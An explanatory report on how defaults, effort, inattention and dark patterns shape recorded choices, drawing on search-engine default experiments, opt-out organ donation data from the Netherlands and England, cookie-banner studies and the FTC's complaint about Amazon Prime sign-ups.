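The simplest explanation for why people keep defaults is that changing them takes effort. People may have to find a menu, work out what the options mean and compare them. If effort is the cause, keeping a default shows that changing it wasn't worth the trouble. Someone who keeps a default they could change with one tap probably has no strong objection to it, but they may object quite strongly if changing it would take twenty minutes.

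Inattention produces the same record for a different reason. Someone who has forgotten a setting, or never knew about it, hasn't weighed the benefits of changing it against the effort, so keeping the default isn't evidence of how much they like it. Making the setting easier to change won't help them until something draws their attention to it.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, designed a field experiment that separates these causes from each other and from preference. Google is the default search engine in the Chrome browser, and Microsoft's Bing is the default in Edge. The share of people who have moved to the other search engine is, in their model:

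share = (1 − φ) × S(Δ − σ(1 − δ))

Here φ is the proportion of people who never pay attention to the choice. Δ is how much better people think the alternative is than the default, and is negative if they think it worse. σ is the one-off switching cost, and δ is the weight people give to the next two-week period relative to the present one, so multiplying by (1 − δ) spreads the cost over time. S gives the proportion of people whose personal taste for the default is weak enough for them to switch. A small share could therefore result from an inferior product, mistaken beliefs about it, a high switching cost or a lot of inattention, and market shares alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

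The researchers recruited desktop users in the United States in early 2024 and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final sample had 1,461 people, 96% of whom used Google. One group had to choose a default search engine and then received instructions for setting it. This removed most of the effort and inattention, but only 1.2% of Google users switched to Bing. Among the much smaller number of Bing users, 14% switched to Google. On this evidence, nearly all the Google users would have chosen the default they already had.

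That choice depended on what they knew of Bing. In another group, the researchers offered Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% switched. The users then had to choose a default again, without payment, and 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. When the researchers later asked people who had kept Bing why, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. So an earlier default can partly shape an active choice, if it kept the person from trying anything else.

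Another group received $10 to make Bing their default for only two days, and no instructions after that. Bing's share of the group's searches was 73% during those two days, 50% a week after the start, 44% after two weeks and about 40% from the fourth week. This gradual decline suggests that inattention, and not only effort, kept people on Bing, since they probably noticed the setting at different times. If effort were the only obstacle, people who thought Google worth the trouble of switching would have gone back as soon as the two days ended, and the rest would have stayed with Bing.

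Of those still using Bing at the end, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching costs were negligible and that 34% of users were persistently inattentive. The estimate of negligible switching costs is more plausible for a desktop browser than for a phone, where the setting may be harder to find.

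A payment can also show how strong a preference is. Offering people $1 to use Bing for two weeks brought its share to 31%, while offering $25 brought it only to 74%. Many Google users were therefore nearly indifferent and a sizeable minority were very attached to Google, but the two groups' logs would have looked much the same before the experiment. In the model, making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 points and leave the average consumer $73 a year worse off, because many people would stay on Bing despite strongly preferring Google.

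The participants were survey-takers who may be unusually responsive to small payments. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research and one had been a litigation consultant for Google. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes a 15-condition experiment that extends the question to iPhones and changes the default automatically. The researchers were still collecting data when they wrote the paper. Some of their participants choose from a list that puts Google last or omits it, because the layout of a choice screen could also affect what people choose. Mozilla's *Can browser choice screens be effective?* (2023) warns that such screens would work less well if a phone's manufacturer listed its own browser first. Mozilla would gain from a better position on the list for its own browser, Firefox.

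### Advice and loss

People may also keep a default because they take it as a recommendation. Someone installing an app might reasonably assume that its makers know which setting works best. To test this, researchers can change what people believe about whoever set the default, without changing the options or the number of clicks. If defaults stuck only because of effort and inattention, this would not affect what people chose. *The Skeptical Shopper* (Brown and Krishna, 2004) found that the effect of a default on product choices depended on how shoppers interpreted it, and that it could backfire when they suspected the seller's motives.

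Keeping a default for this reason can be a real decision, in which the person has considered the matter and followed what looked like advice. But the decision is evidence of trust in the company as much as of a preference for the option, so it doesn't reliably show what the person would do if they learned that the company had chosen the setting for its own benefit. The default also changes which option the person thinks is better, so it does more than frame the choice.

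The last main explanation is that people measure gains and losses from the default. Giving up something they already have feels worse than failing to acquire it, so each option looks better when it is the default. Isaac Dinner, Eric Johnson and colleagues tested this in *Partitioning Default Effects* (2011) with a choice between cheap, inefficient light bulbs and expensive, efficient ones. They proposed that a default leads people to think first of reasons for keeping it. When they changed the order in which people considered the two bulbs, the default effect shrank, even though the effort of switching and the advice implied by the default stayed the same.

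This explanation is the hardest to deal with for anyone trying to infer preferences, because the person who keeps the default does prefer it at that moment, but would have preferred the other option if that had been the default. Analysts may have no earlier preference to recover. Requiring an answer removes the starting point from which people count losses, but the answer can still depend on the wording, as it did in 2002.

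Shakhina and colleagues' experiment partly tests whether people regret keeping a default. After participants had browsed the simulated feed, the researchers asked everyone whether they wanted to keep their setting or change it. The question was hard to miss and took little effort to answer. The default had moved nine in every hundred people away from the reduced feed. If most of them had disliked the result, noticeably more people should have changed their setting in the group with the default than in the group without one. But 87% of the group without a default kept their original choice, and the rate with the default was not significantly different. The people the default moved may have had only a weak preference, or may have come to treat the setting as their own. They also used the fictional network for only a few minutes, which may have been too short for them to become dissatisfied.

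### How large is the average effect?

In *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 default experiments and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). If half of people would choose an option when they had to opt in, an effect of that size would mean that about 77% would end up with it when they had to opt out.

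That interval describes the uncertainty in the average. Individual experiments varied much more widely, and some found no effect or a reversed one. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller ones on environmental choices. Their effects were also larger when people seemed to treat the default as advice or feel that they already had the option, which fits the explanations based on recommendation and loss.

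In *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations across several kinds of nudge, changes in presentation meant to steer people without removing options. That average may be too high, because journals are more likely to accept experiments that find an effect. In a reply the same year, Maximilian Maier and colleagues adjusted the same data for publication bias and reduced the estimate to 0.04, with an interval that reached down to zero. But they judged the evidence inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults.

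Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided the problem by obtaining the complete records of two organisations that run nudge trials for American governments. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in academic journals. This is good evidence that published studies overstate the effects of nudges in general. It is weaker evidence about defaults, because the trials mostly tested letters, reminders and similar messages. The preregistered search engine experiment still found a large and lasting effect.

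An analyst shouldn't use the average default effect to correct a particular log, because the effect can differ greatly even when the options are nearly identical. A question about health surveys produced a default effect of about 30 points in 2002 and roughly none when Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated it.

### Defaults that firms want users to leave

In most of these experiments, nobody was trying to persuade participants to abandon the default. The legal scholar Lauren Willis argued in *When Nudges Fail* (2013) that this greatly affects whether people keep it. American policymakers had been impressed that most workers stayed in a pension plan once their employer had enrolled them automatically, but employers and plan managers had little reason to push workers out.

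Her main contrasting case is bank overdrafts. In 2010, a Federal Reserve rule stopped American banks from charging overdraft fees on cash-machine withdrawals and one-off debit-card payments unless the customer had opted in. The banks, which stood to lose a lot of revenue, promoted overdraft cover by post, by phone and in branches. Many customers opted in, including many of those who overdrew most often and so paid the most in fees.

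Willis explains how banks used the usual causes of inertia to move customers away from the default. They made opting in to overdraft cover very easy, and customers who did nothing could expect to hear from them again. They presented the cover as a protection customers were about to lose, so the fear of loss favoured opting in. The bank's explicit advice could also outweigh any recommendation customers read into the default. She concludes that a default will be weak when a motivated firm opposes it and has access to the consumer, and when the decision is confusing and people are unsure what they want.

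She applied the argument to online tracking in *Why Not Privacy by Default?* (2014). She argued that a default allowing tracking would stick too well, because companies would leave it in place and few people would find the setting. But she thought users would too easily give up a default that forbids tracking, because websites could keep asking them to, as many now do with consent banners. She also doubted that forbidding tracking by default would make companies explain themselves, as Ayres and Gertner hoped a penalty default would, because a company can get a user to click without giving a useful explanation.

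Many people refused to let apps track them when shown Apple's prompt, although app companies badly wanted permission. This is consistent with Willis's argument. Apple controls the prompt, and users can stop apps from showing it, so the companies had the motive she describes but not the same access to the consumer. Her argument also means that leaving a default isn't always better evidence of what someone wants than keeping it. A bank's log might record an active choice of overdraft cover by a customer who agreed at the fourth request because they thought their card would otherwise stop working.

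### Telling a kept default from a decision

A log can't distinguish a decision from a default that was simply left in place unless it records the default in force at the time, whether the user acted, and when the setting was on screen. Someone who opens the settings page, reads the options and leaves the switch alone has made a decision, but the stored value is the same as for someone who never opened the page. If the service logs only changes, neither person appears in the log.

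The remaining fields help an analyst assess the possible causes. The number of steps needed to change the setting helps in judging effort, and the dates of any reminders help in judging inattention. The log should include the exact wording, which can affect the user's choice more than the default does and may contain a recommendation. It should also include any payment or repeated request that preceded a change, and whether the user had ever tried the alternative. Changes the company made on the user's behalf need their own label so that they are not mistaken for the user's choices.

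Allcott and colleagues' extension recorded the time of each search and whether it began in the browser's address bar, which uses the default search engine, or on a search engine's own website. Combined with the payment dates, these records showed that people gradually returned to Google over several weeks. They didn't show which of the people still using Bing liked it and which had forgotten to change back, so the researchers had to ask them.

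## Organ donation: what a default yes reveals

In a country with an opt-out law, a donor register entry that lists a patient as willing to donate may show only that the patient did nothing. After the patient dies, doctors and relatives have to decide what the entry shows about the patient's wishes. They can't ask the patient about it, whereas the researchers who paid people to use Bing could later ask those people why they had kept it.

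Much of the interest in this subject began with a 2003 article by Daniel Goldstein and Eric Johnson, who had run the 2002 experiment on health surveys. They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group learned that residents were not donors unless they signed up, another learned that residents were donors unless they objected, and a third had to choose without a default. Participants could change the default with one click. Under opt-in, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% under opt-out and 79% when people had to choose. Opt-in therefore seemed to miss many people who would have agreed if asked.

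Johnson and Goldstein also compared 11 European countries. Consent averaged about 98% in the seven opt-out countries and about 15% in the four opt-in countries, as Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) recall in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*. But the 15% had registered as donors, while the 98% were everyone who had not registered an objection, including anyone who had never heard of the law.

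### Registered consent, family consent and donation

The 98% is a consent rate, not a donation rate. In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019) distinguish the consent rate, the share of citizens who have given permission, from the donation rate, the share of eligible donors from whom surgeons remove organs. Family consent is a step between the two, measured as the share of families who agree when hospital staff approach them about donation. They note that in most countries the family makes the final decision, officially or unofficially. Austria is an exception, where doctors can proceed without consulting relatives if the patient had not opted out.

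A default directly changes only registered consent, and most registered people never become donors. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that in England in 2025, nurses audited 27,865 deaths in intensive care and emergency departments and identified 5,714 potential donors. That year, 1,207 people became donors.

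An experiment in Steffel and colleagues' review shows that a default can greatly change an early step without changing the later ones. Researchers offered 4,005 British adults a link to the official organ donor register. The box accepting the offer was already ticked for some and empty for others. Agreement and visits to the site were 53% higher with the ticked box, but fewer than 1% of all participants completed a registration. An analyst would have found a large effect of the default in a log of site visits, but almost no interest in donating in a log of registrations.

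### Do opt-out laws increase donation?

Dallacker and colleagues compared countries with their own past. They found 39 opt-out countries, but only Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales had both a real change of practice and enough data from before and after it. In outline, their model is:

log odds of donation = country's starting level + country's trend × year + γ × opt-out + δ × pandemic

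"Odds" means the odds that a member of the population becomes a deceased donor in a given year. "Opt-out" is 1 when the law is in force and 0 otherwise, and "pandemic" is 1 from 2020 to 2022. The trend matters because the odds were already rising by about 2.7% a year on average, and in a simple before-and-after comparison that rise would look like an effect of the law.

In the model, opt-out lowered the odds by an estimated 1.7%, with a 95% credible interval from a 6.6% decrease to a 3.5% increase. The log Bayes factor for including the law was −5.07, so the data were about 160 times more probable under a model in which the law had no effect. That ratio depends partly on the range of effect sizes the researchers considered plausible beforehand, but halving or doubling the width of that range didn't change the conclusion. They also found no sign that donation began to rise faster after the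 change.

Steffel and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion. They reviewed 14 studies that compared countries over time and found that donation rates averaged roughly 30% higher under opt-out, although they list three of the studies as showing no clear difference. These comparisons are difficult to interpret because opt-out countries differ from opt-in countries in other ways. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* (Felder and Abbasi, 2025) uses a sample of 26 countries. Catholics are a majority in ten of the 16 opt-out countries but only two of the ten opt-in countries, and all five countries with English-style common law have opt-in. Spain has an opt-out law and the highest donation rate in the world, but Dallacker and colleagues point out that donation there only began to rise ten years after the law, following investment in hospital coordinators and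 training.

The best evidence for opt-out comes from two of the countries that Dallacker and colleagues studied. Schulze Spuentrup (2023), in *Does Implementing Opt-Out Solve The Organ Shortage Problem?*, compared Argentina and Wales with "synthetic" versions of themselves. Each synthetic version is a mix of countries that kept opt-in, weighted to resemble the real country before its law changed. Synthetic Argentina is 54% Scotland and 27% Germany, and the rest is Northern Ireland and Ireland. After its 2005 law, Argentina averaged 13.9 donors per million people a year, counting only donation after brain death, which was 40% higher than the 9.9 of its synthetic version. Wales was 34% higher than its synthetic version in the four years after its law changed.

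But Argentina's rise began about two years before the law. Schulze Spuentrup attributes this to the public debate, but whatever started the rise may also have continued it. The steepest increase came after 2016, around the time that a 12-year-old girl died after campaigning for donation while waiting for a heart, and a later law weakened the family's veto. To check whether chance could explain the results, Schulze Spuentrup repeated the analysis as if each of the 12 comparison countries had also changed its law. Of the 13 countries, Wales departed furthest from its synthetic version, relative to the gap between them before the law, and Argentina came second in its own test. A country picked at random would come first one time in 13, or about 8%, so even the Welsh result is only moderately strong.

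The two studies are easier to reconcile if the effect varies by country. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six places that changed to opt-out with 18 that kept opt-in, using data from 2000 to 2023. Relative to the comparison group, deceased donors rose most in Argentina and Wales, by about five per million people in each, and fell by about three per million in England. The changes in Slovakia, Scotland and the Netherlands were too small to distinguish from zero. The average change across the six was a rise of 1.2 per million, or 7%, which was not statistically significant.

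Güntürkün and colleagues also found 4.6 fewer living donors per million people after the change, a significant fall of 29%. Living donors usually give a kidney, often to a relative. The researchers suggest that people become less willing to donate because they think the new law has solved the shortage. In their survey, Austrians, who have opt-out, were less willing than Germans, who have opt-in, to donate to a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger, but just as willing to donate to close family. That difference can't explain most of the fall if altruistic donations are as rare elsewhere as in Britain, where they make up 10% of living kidney donations, according to the paper.

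Felder and Abbasi suggest another reason, that people have less need to give a kidney to a relative who can expect one from a deceased donor. But in England deceased donation fell too. The size of the fall in living donation is also uncertain. *Negative Spillover Effects of Opt-out Defaults* (2024) estimated it at 62% and found a significant 18% rise in deceased donors. That paper is an earlier version of Güntürkün and colleagues' study, with a different set of countries and data only to 2019. If living donation did fall, the default changed a behaviour that the donor register doesn't cover.

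### Four answers in the Dutch register

England and the Netherlands both moved to opt-out systems in 2020 but keep very different records. An English adult can register a yes or a no, and the law presumes consent from most people who do neither. By January 2026, 40% of England's population had registered a yes and 4% a no, according to Jansen and colleagues, several of whom work for the two countries' transplant organisations.

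The Dutch government wrote to every adult to ask for a decision. According to the website of the Donorregister, the national donor register, people who fill in nothing are registered as having "no objection". This entry permits donation, as "yes" does, but the two are recorded separately.

| Entry in the Dutch register | How it arises | Share, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, I want to be a donor | The person chose it | 34% |
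| No objection | The person did not respond | 24% |
| No, I do not want to be a donor | The person chose it | 31% |
| Next of kin or a named person decides | The person chose it | 11% |

Registered refusals are almost eight times as common in the Netherlands as in England. Attitudes may differ, but so does the way people register. About 89% of English opt-in registrations are made while applying for or renewing a driving licence, whereas refusing takes a separate step that is possible only through a website or the health service's app. England's 4% rate of registered refusals is therefore a poor estimate of how many people object.

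Jansen and colleagues' yearly counts of potential donors in Dutch intensive care show what happened to people who had not previously registered a choice. The table combines the three years before the law and the last four years, and leaves out patients if staff did not look up their entry in the donor register.

| Entry of potential donors | 2017–2019 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 23.2% | 28.8% |
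| No objection | did not exist | 19.9% |
| No | 17.9% | 38.2% |
| Next of kin or a named person decides | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| No entry | 51.7% | 5.3% |

The share with no entry fell by 46 percentage points. "No" gained about 20 points, "yes" gained fewer than six, and most of the rest went to "no objection". The table covers different patients in different years, so it can't be used to trace any one person's decision. But it suggests that when the Dutch government asked people who had been silent, many more of them refused than agreed. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, by contrast, 79% agreed when they had to choose.

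Some of the refusals may have been a reaction to the law. Steffel and colleagues report that many Dutch people who had already registered as donors changed their entry to a refusal when the country adopted an opt-out system. An active choice can therefore reflect a person's opinion of the default as well as the option.

The Dutch family consent rate rose from 48% in 2020 to 60% in 2021, and was still 56% in 2025. Much of that rise probably comes from a change in which families were counted. Once a patient had registered a "no", staff often had no reason to approach the family, so the rate no longer included many of the families most likely to refuse.

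Overall consent, which counts every potential donor, including those who had registered a refusal, hardly changed. It was 33.8% in 2017–2019 and 35.8% in 2022–2025, and the difference is not statistically significant. The two Dutch rows in Jansen and colleagues' table of overall consent appear to be swapped. The table lists 3,023 potential donors after the law and 4,685 before it, but their yearly counts add up to 3,023 for 2017–2019 and 4,685 for 2022–2025. The corrected order also fits their statement that consent rose slightly.

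The number of Dutch donors rose to a record 360 in 2024. The Dutch Transplant Foundation credits this partly to growth in registered permission, which it counts as "yes" and "no objection" combined. It also credits donation after euthanasia and machines that flush organs with fluid, which let doctors assess organs better and accept more of them.

### How families treat a default yes

Dutch families generally supported donation when the patient had registered a "yes". When the entry was "no objection", they declined in more than half of cases. When the patient had left the decision to the next of kin, consent ranged from 28% to 52%. Families therefore seem to have given "no objection" little more weight than no instruction.

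English families also refused in more than half of the cases where the law presumed consent. McLaughlin and Mays (2024), in *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*, found that the public did not understand presumed consent and did not regard it as equal to a registered yes. The Act was meant to make relatives support the patient's decision instead of making their own, but Jansen and colleagues report that many relatives still saw themselves as the main decision-makers. A working group set up by the health department and the transplant service now advises staff not to mention the law to grieving families, because doing so could provoke resistance.

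Felder and Abbasi describe a model that helps explain why relatives find silence hard to interpret. Let v be how much a person prefers donating to not donating, and c the burden of registering a decision. Under opt-in, people register as donors only if v is greater than c. Under opt-out, they register an objection only if v is less than −c. Anyone whose v lies between −c and c stays silent under either law and gets whatever the law presumes.

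In this simple version, even the strongest supporters have no reason to register under opt-out, so people who don't register could feel anything from enthusiasm to mild opposition. Dutch supporters do have a reason to register, because relatives are more likely to respect a registered "yes". If most strong supporters and strong opponents register, the people left under "no objection" will mostly have weak preferences, and relatives would be right to infer little from that entry.

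The model assumes that people noticed the question. Holland Times' *Organ donor numbers are on the rise due to the Dutch opt-out system* reports that about 41% of Dutch people aged 18 to 25 have not registered a choice, compared with 24% of all adults. Many may have strong views they haven't got round to registering, or may never have thought about dying. Either way, people who keep the default are not a random sample of the population.

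An opt-out law can also mean that fewer people leave their relatives a clear statement of their wishes. Steffel and colleagues cite a study of European Union countries in which people under opt-out were less likely to actively register a preference, although donation rates were higher under opt-out. Dallacker and colleagues cite experiments in which people saw a presumed wish to donate as weaker and more ambiguous than a stated one.

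Relatives may have objections of their own, so a family's refusal doesn't show that the patient was unwilling. Jansen and colleagues describe Dutch research in which doctors raised the subject in four ways that gave the family different amounts of influence. The refusals measure how relatives and doctors interpret a default yes, rather than how many people who never registered a choice would have said no.

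In England, family consent fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. The government-commissioned evaluation concluded that the opt-out law was unlikely to have caused the fall. The timing partly supports this conclusion, since consent was still 66% in 2021 and fell gradually afterwards. Among potential donors whose status staff knew, the share with a registered yes rose from 34% in 2021 to 37% in 2025, even as family consent fell.

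Jansen and colleagues suggest several other causes. The change coincided with the pandemic, and public opinion of the National Health Service then fell sharply. In 2020, 70% of people in YouGov's polling rated it as good, but since October 2022 more than 60% have consistently rated it as bad. Opinion of the service correlated with family consent at 0.73, although any two measures that decline over the same few years will be correlated. The transplant service's surveys also found less awareness of the donation system and weaker support for donation in principle. The researchers add that having both opt-in and opt-out registration may confuse people, and that the public campaigns presented the two as equally good choices. These causes can't be separated using national totals.

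### What a single yes/no field would lose

The Dutch statistics office, CBS, announced in a headline that *8.1 million adults are registered for organ donation*. The 2025 total combines 4.78 million people who consented with 3.33 million (41% of the total) who never responded. Readers can separate the two groups because CBS publishes both numbers. If the register had stored only "yes" or "no", neither CBS nor a hospital could have told them apart.

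The loss would also distort trends. Suppose families accept 90% of registered yeses and 45% of default ones. With defaults making up 41% of all yeses, families would accept 0.59 × 90% + 0.41 × 45%, or about 72%. If the share of defaults rose to 60%, acceptance would fall to 63%, even if families treated each kind of yes as before. An analyst with a single field for both kinds might conclude that families were turning against donation.

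In England's audit, the share of all potential donors with a recorded yes on the register rose from 25% in 2017 to 33% in 2025. Among those whose registration status was known, however, the share fell from 88% to 37%. This fall is misleading as a measure of support because the group with a known status changed. In 2017, the status of 71% of potential donors was unknown, because staff had not checked the register or had not written down the result. By 2025, after a change in how staff recorded the data, only 12% were unknown. Staff had probably been documenting the register mainly when it contained a decision. Readers can see this only because the audit counted "not checked" separately from "not registered".

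Like a stored website setting, "no objection" in the Dutch register doesn't distinguish people who considered the default from people who never noticed it. If the register kept every change with its date, it would show which entries people made under the old default and which refusals replaced an earlier yes.

### From donors to clicks

An online default can affect outcomes much more than an organ donation law can. A person recorded as having "no objection" can donate only if they die in a rare way that makes donation possible, and relatives or doctors can still prevent it. When autoplay is on, the next video starts without any further step. The small effect of opt-out laws on donation is therefore no reason to think that website defaults have small effects.

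An unchanged website setting may also reveal less than "no objection" does. The Dutch government wrote to every adult about the donation decision and explained what would happen if they did not reply. Many users have never been asked a comparable question about autoplay or AI training.

In other respects, clicks are easier to interpret than donor entries. Most people never learn what their donor entry will lead to, and they can't try donation and reconsider. Viewers regularly see the results of autoplay and can stop a video or change the setting, so their later behaviour adds evidence that a donor register can't provide. However, relatives may be asked whether a person really wanted to donate, and nobody makes a similar check on a viewing log.

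## Dark patterns and the choices they produce

A dark pattern is an interface design that uses deception, pressure or obstruction to steer users to a choice that serves the operator. Defaults mostly affect people who do nothing, and an analyst who knows the default can be suspicious of the entries it produces. Many dark patterns instead end in a click, which the log records as an active choice. An active choice is normally better evidence of what someone wants than an unchanged default, but in these cases the user may not have known what they were agreeing to or may have given up trying to refuse.

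### What the log contains afterwards

For someone reading a log, sorting dark patterns by how they affect the choice is more useful than using the many names designers and lawyers have for particular patterns.

| What the design does | Example | What the log contains | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides an option | "Reject" is on a second screen | A click on "Accept" | The user compared both options and preferred to accept |
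| Makes an option slower | Joining takes one click and cancelling takes six | A subscription that continues | The subscriber is satisfied |
| Asks again until the answer changes | An app requests access to contacts every week | One "yes" | The user agreed when asked |
| Misleads about consequences | A delivery button also starts a subscription | A new subscription | The user wanted to subscribe |
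| Resets a setting | A feed returns to recommended posts each time the app opens | Many hours in the recommended feed | The user likes recommended posts best |

Obstruction sometimes leaves more evidence than the other designs. If the service records page views, an analyst may find people who opened the cancellation page, clicked through two or three screens and left while still subscribed. In the list of current subscriptions, these people look the same as satisfied customers.

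Repeated requests can get most users to agree even if they refuse nearly every time they are asked. Suppose an app asks for access to contacts once a week until the user agrees, and every user has a 10% chance of agreeing each time, perhaps because they are in a hurry. After ten weeks, about 65% of users will have agreed (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a database that stores only the current value of the setting will contain none of the refusals.

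### An experiment with an unwanted service

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) measured how much such designs can influence people's choices. They surveyed nearly 2,000 American adults about privacy, then offered them a data protection and identity theft plan, free at first, then for a monthly fee. Participants believed their own money was at stake, although the researchers never charged them, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*.

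The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild condition, the first screen offered an "accept" button marked as recommended and a vaguer button for other options. To refuse, people had to press the second button, state that they did not want to protect their data or credit history, and give a reason. The aggressive condition added screens of information about identity theft, each with a ten-second wait, and then a confusingly worded question about whether people really wanted to decline.

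Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results to California's privacy regulator in two forms, one of which treats people who quit the experiment as having declined:

| Condition | Accepted | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

If the groups were otherwise alike, and the dark patterns didn't put off anyone who would have accepted a plain offer, then 31 of every 42 acceptances in the aggressive condition (nearly three-quarters) came from people who would have refused the plain offer. In the mild condition, it was 15 of every 26 (more than half). The gap between the two columns implies that roughly one in eight people in the aggressive condition quit before finishing. A log of completed choices would omit them, though many were probably among the people most opposed to the offer.

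Luguri and Strahilevitz also varied the monthly fee and found that it made no real difference to acceptance when they used dark patterns. Economists usually estimate how much people value something from how quickly purchases fall as the price rises. An analyst using that method here would conclude that customers valued the plan so highly that they hardly cared what it cost.

A second experiment tested the designs separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective, while messages urging people to act immediately did not increase purchases. The aggressive version in the first experiment made people angry, but the mild one did not, so a company can't rely on complaints to find out whether its design misleads people. The mild version also worked better on less educated participants, which could look like greater demand for the plan in that group when it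 appears in a log.

### Cookie banners with and without a reject button

European law requires websites to ask before storing most tracking cookies, small files that let companies recognise a browser when it returns. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Planet49 case that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent.

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Christine Utz and colleagues (2019) tested different consent notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors were more willing to accept tracking when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. The researchers concluded that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would allow third-party tracking if the notice asked about each purpose and left every box unticked.

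Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, found that removing the reject button from the first page of a consent banner raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while showing more detailed options on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Only 40 people took part in the experiment, so these figures are uncertain. But if half of a website's visitors consented with the button in place and 72% consented without it, about 30% of the consents recorded without the button would depend on its absence.

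In *Designing Consent* (2025), a more recent field experiment, Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Tesary Lin randomly varied the cookie banners that people saw. Without manipulative design, people accepted all cookies more than half of the time. Hiding options behind extra clicks again changed their choices considerably, but visual tricks had less effect.

The studies that found agreement rates below 0.1% and above 50% differed in their participants and websites, but also in what people had to do to agree. Someone who doesn't care much about tracking may click "Accept all" to clear the screen but won't tick a series of empty boxes to be tracked, so neither figure is a good estimate of how many people want tracking.

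Past banners may also affect how people respond to a fair one. Paul Graßl and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, found that most of their 228 participants agreed to every request, whether or not the design favoured agreement. Participants may have learned from years of banners to click "agree" without reading. If so, a website that adds a clear reject button will still record some consents given out of habits formed elsewhere.

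### Ordinary defaults, honest persuasion and the law

Researchers and legislators disagree about which designs are dark patterns. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) reviewed 20 research papers together with legal materials and found no single definition that they shared. One disagreement is about intent. Luguri and Strahilevitz define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express their preferences, or manipulate them into acting.

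The rule in the EU's Digital Services Act depends less on what the designer knew. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Act's preamble covers distortion "either on purpose or in effect". California's privacy law similarly refers to an interface with the "substantial effect" of impairing a user's autonomy or choice. A definition based on effects is more useful to an analyst, because a user's "yes" is no better as evidence when a clumsy form confused them than when a designer set out to trick them.

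The Digital Services Act also mentions three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidelines: giving some options more prominence, repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. The Act's ban on dark patterns doesn't apply where EU consumer or data protection law already covers the practice, so cookie banners mostly come under other rules. Competition Policy International's collection *Dark Patterns* (2023) expresses uncertainty about whether the new legislation would clarify when controversial marketing becomes illegal.

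The United States has no general federal law against dark patterns. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices, and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which sets disclosure, consent and cancellation requirements for online subscriptions that continue until the customer objects. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) against Amazon describes dark patterns as design elements that "trick users into making decisions they would not otherwise have made".

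Without the word "trick", that description would cover every effective default and advertisement. Suppose a shop truthfully tells a customer that a warranty covers theft, and the customer buys it. The shop has changed the decision, but the purchase is good evidence of what the customer wants now that they know more. It would be much weaker evidence if the customer had bought the warranty because they couldn't find the button to decline it.

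Estimates of how common dark patterns are depend heavily on the definition. Linda Di Geronimo and colleagues (2020) found at least one in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps, but they counted designs that seemed to benefit the system instead of the user. In *Research into Potentially Harmful Online Choice Architecture* (2024), written for the British government, Alma Economics found defaults on 49% of 558 websites and apps, but judged that about 64% of these defaults directed people to cheaper or similarly priced options.

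Alma Economics ran an experiment in which 5,889 people used a simulated shop and chose either a delivery option or a protection plan. Some had to make an active choice, while others found the more expensive option already selected or highlighted so that it only looked selected. Preselection made people 60% more likely to choose the expensive plan and 70% more likely to choose the expensive delivery. Highlighting had no effect on either choice.

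People who saw a preselected option also spent 12% less time on the shopping task, which an analyst could easily mistake for confidence. Most participants didn't feel bad about their choices, but those who had seen a preselected option were less likely to say they would choose the same thing again. People who noticed a default were 31% less likely to take the expensive option than people who didn't, though those who noticed may already have been more careful shoppers.

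Alma Economics concluded that the defaults in current use don't generally mislead people or call for immediate intervention. That is reasonable policy advice, but for an analyst, how much a default changes people's choices matters more than whether it is lawful. A legal preselected box can still lead many people to buy protection plans they don't want, and the log will include those purchases.

### Amazon Prime

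The FTC's amended complaint against Amazon alleges that the company enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent and deliberately made it difficult to cancel. Prime, a subscription that includes fast delivery and streaming, cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year at the time.

In one version of Amazon's checkout, the delivery page opened with "FREE Same-Day Delivery with a free trial of Amazon Prime" already selected. A customer who left it selected was choosing a delivery speed and starting a subscription at the same time. The page did not state the price of Prime or that it would renew automatically. A later page let the customer decline, but the button for starting the trial was larger and brighter, and the renewal terms were in small print at the bottom. The total on the final page left out the cost of Prime.

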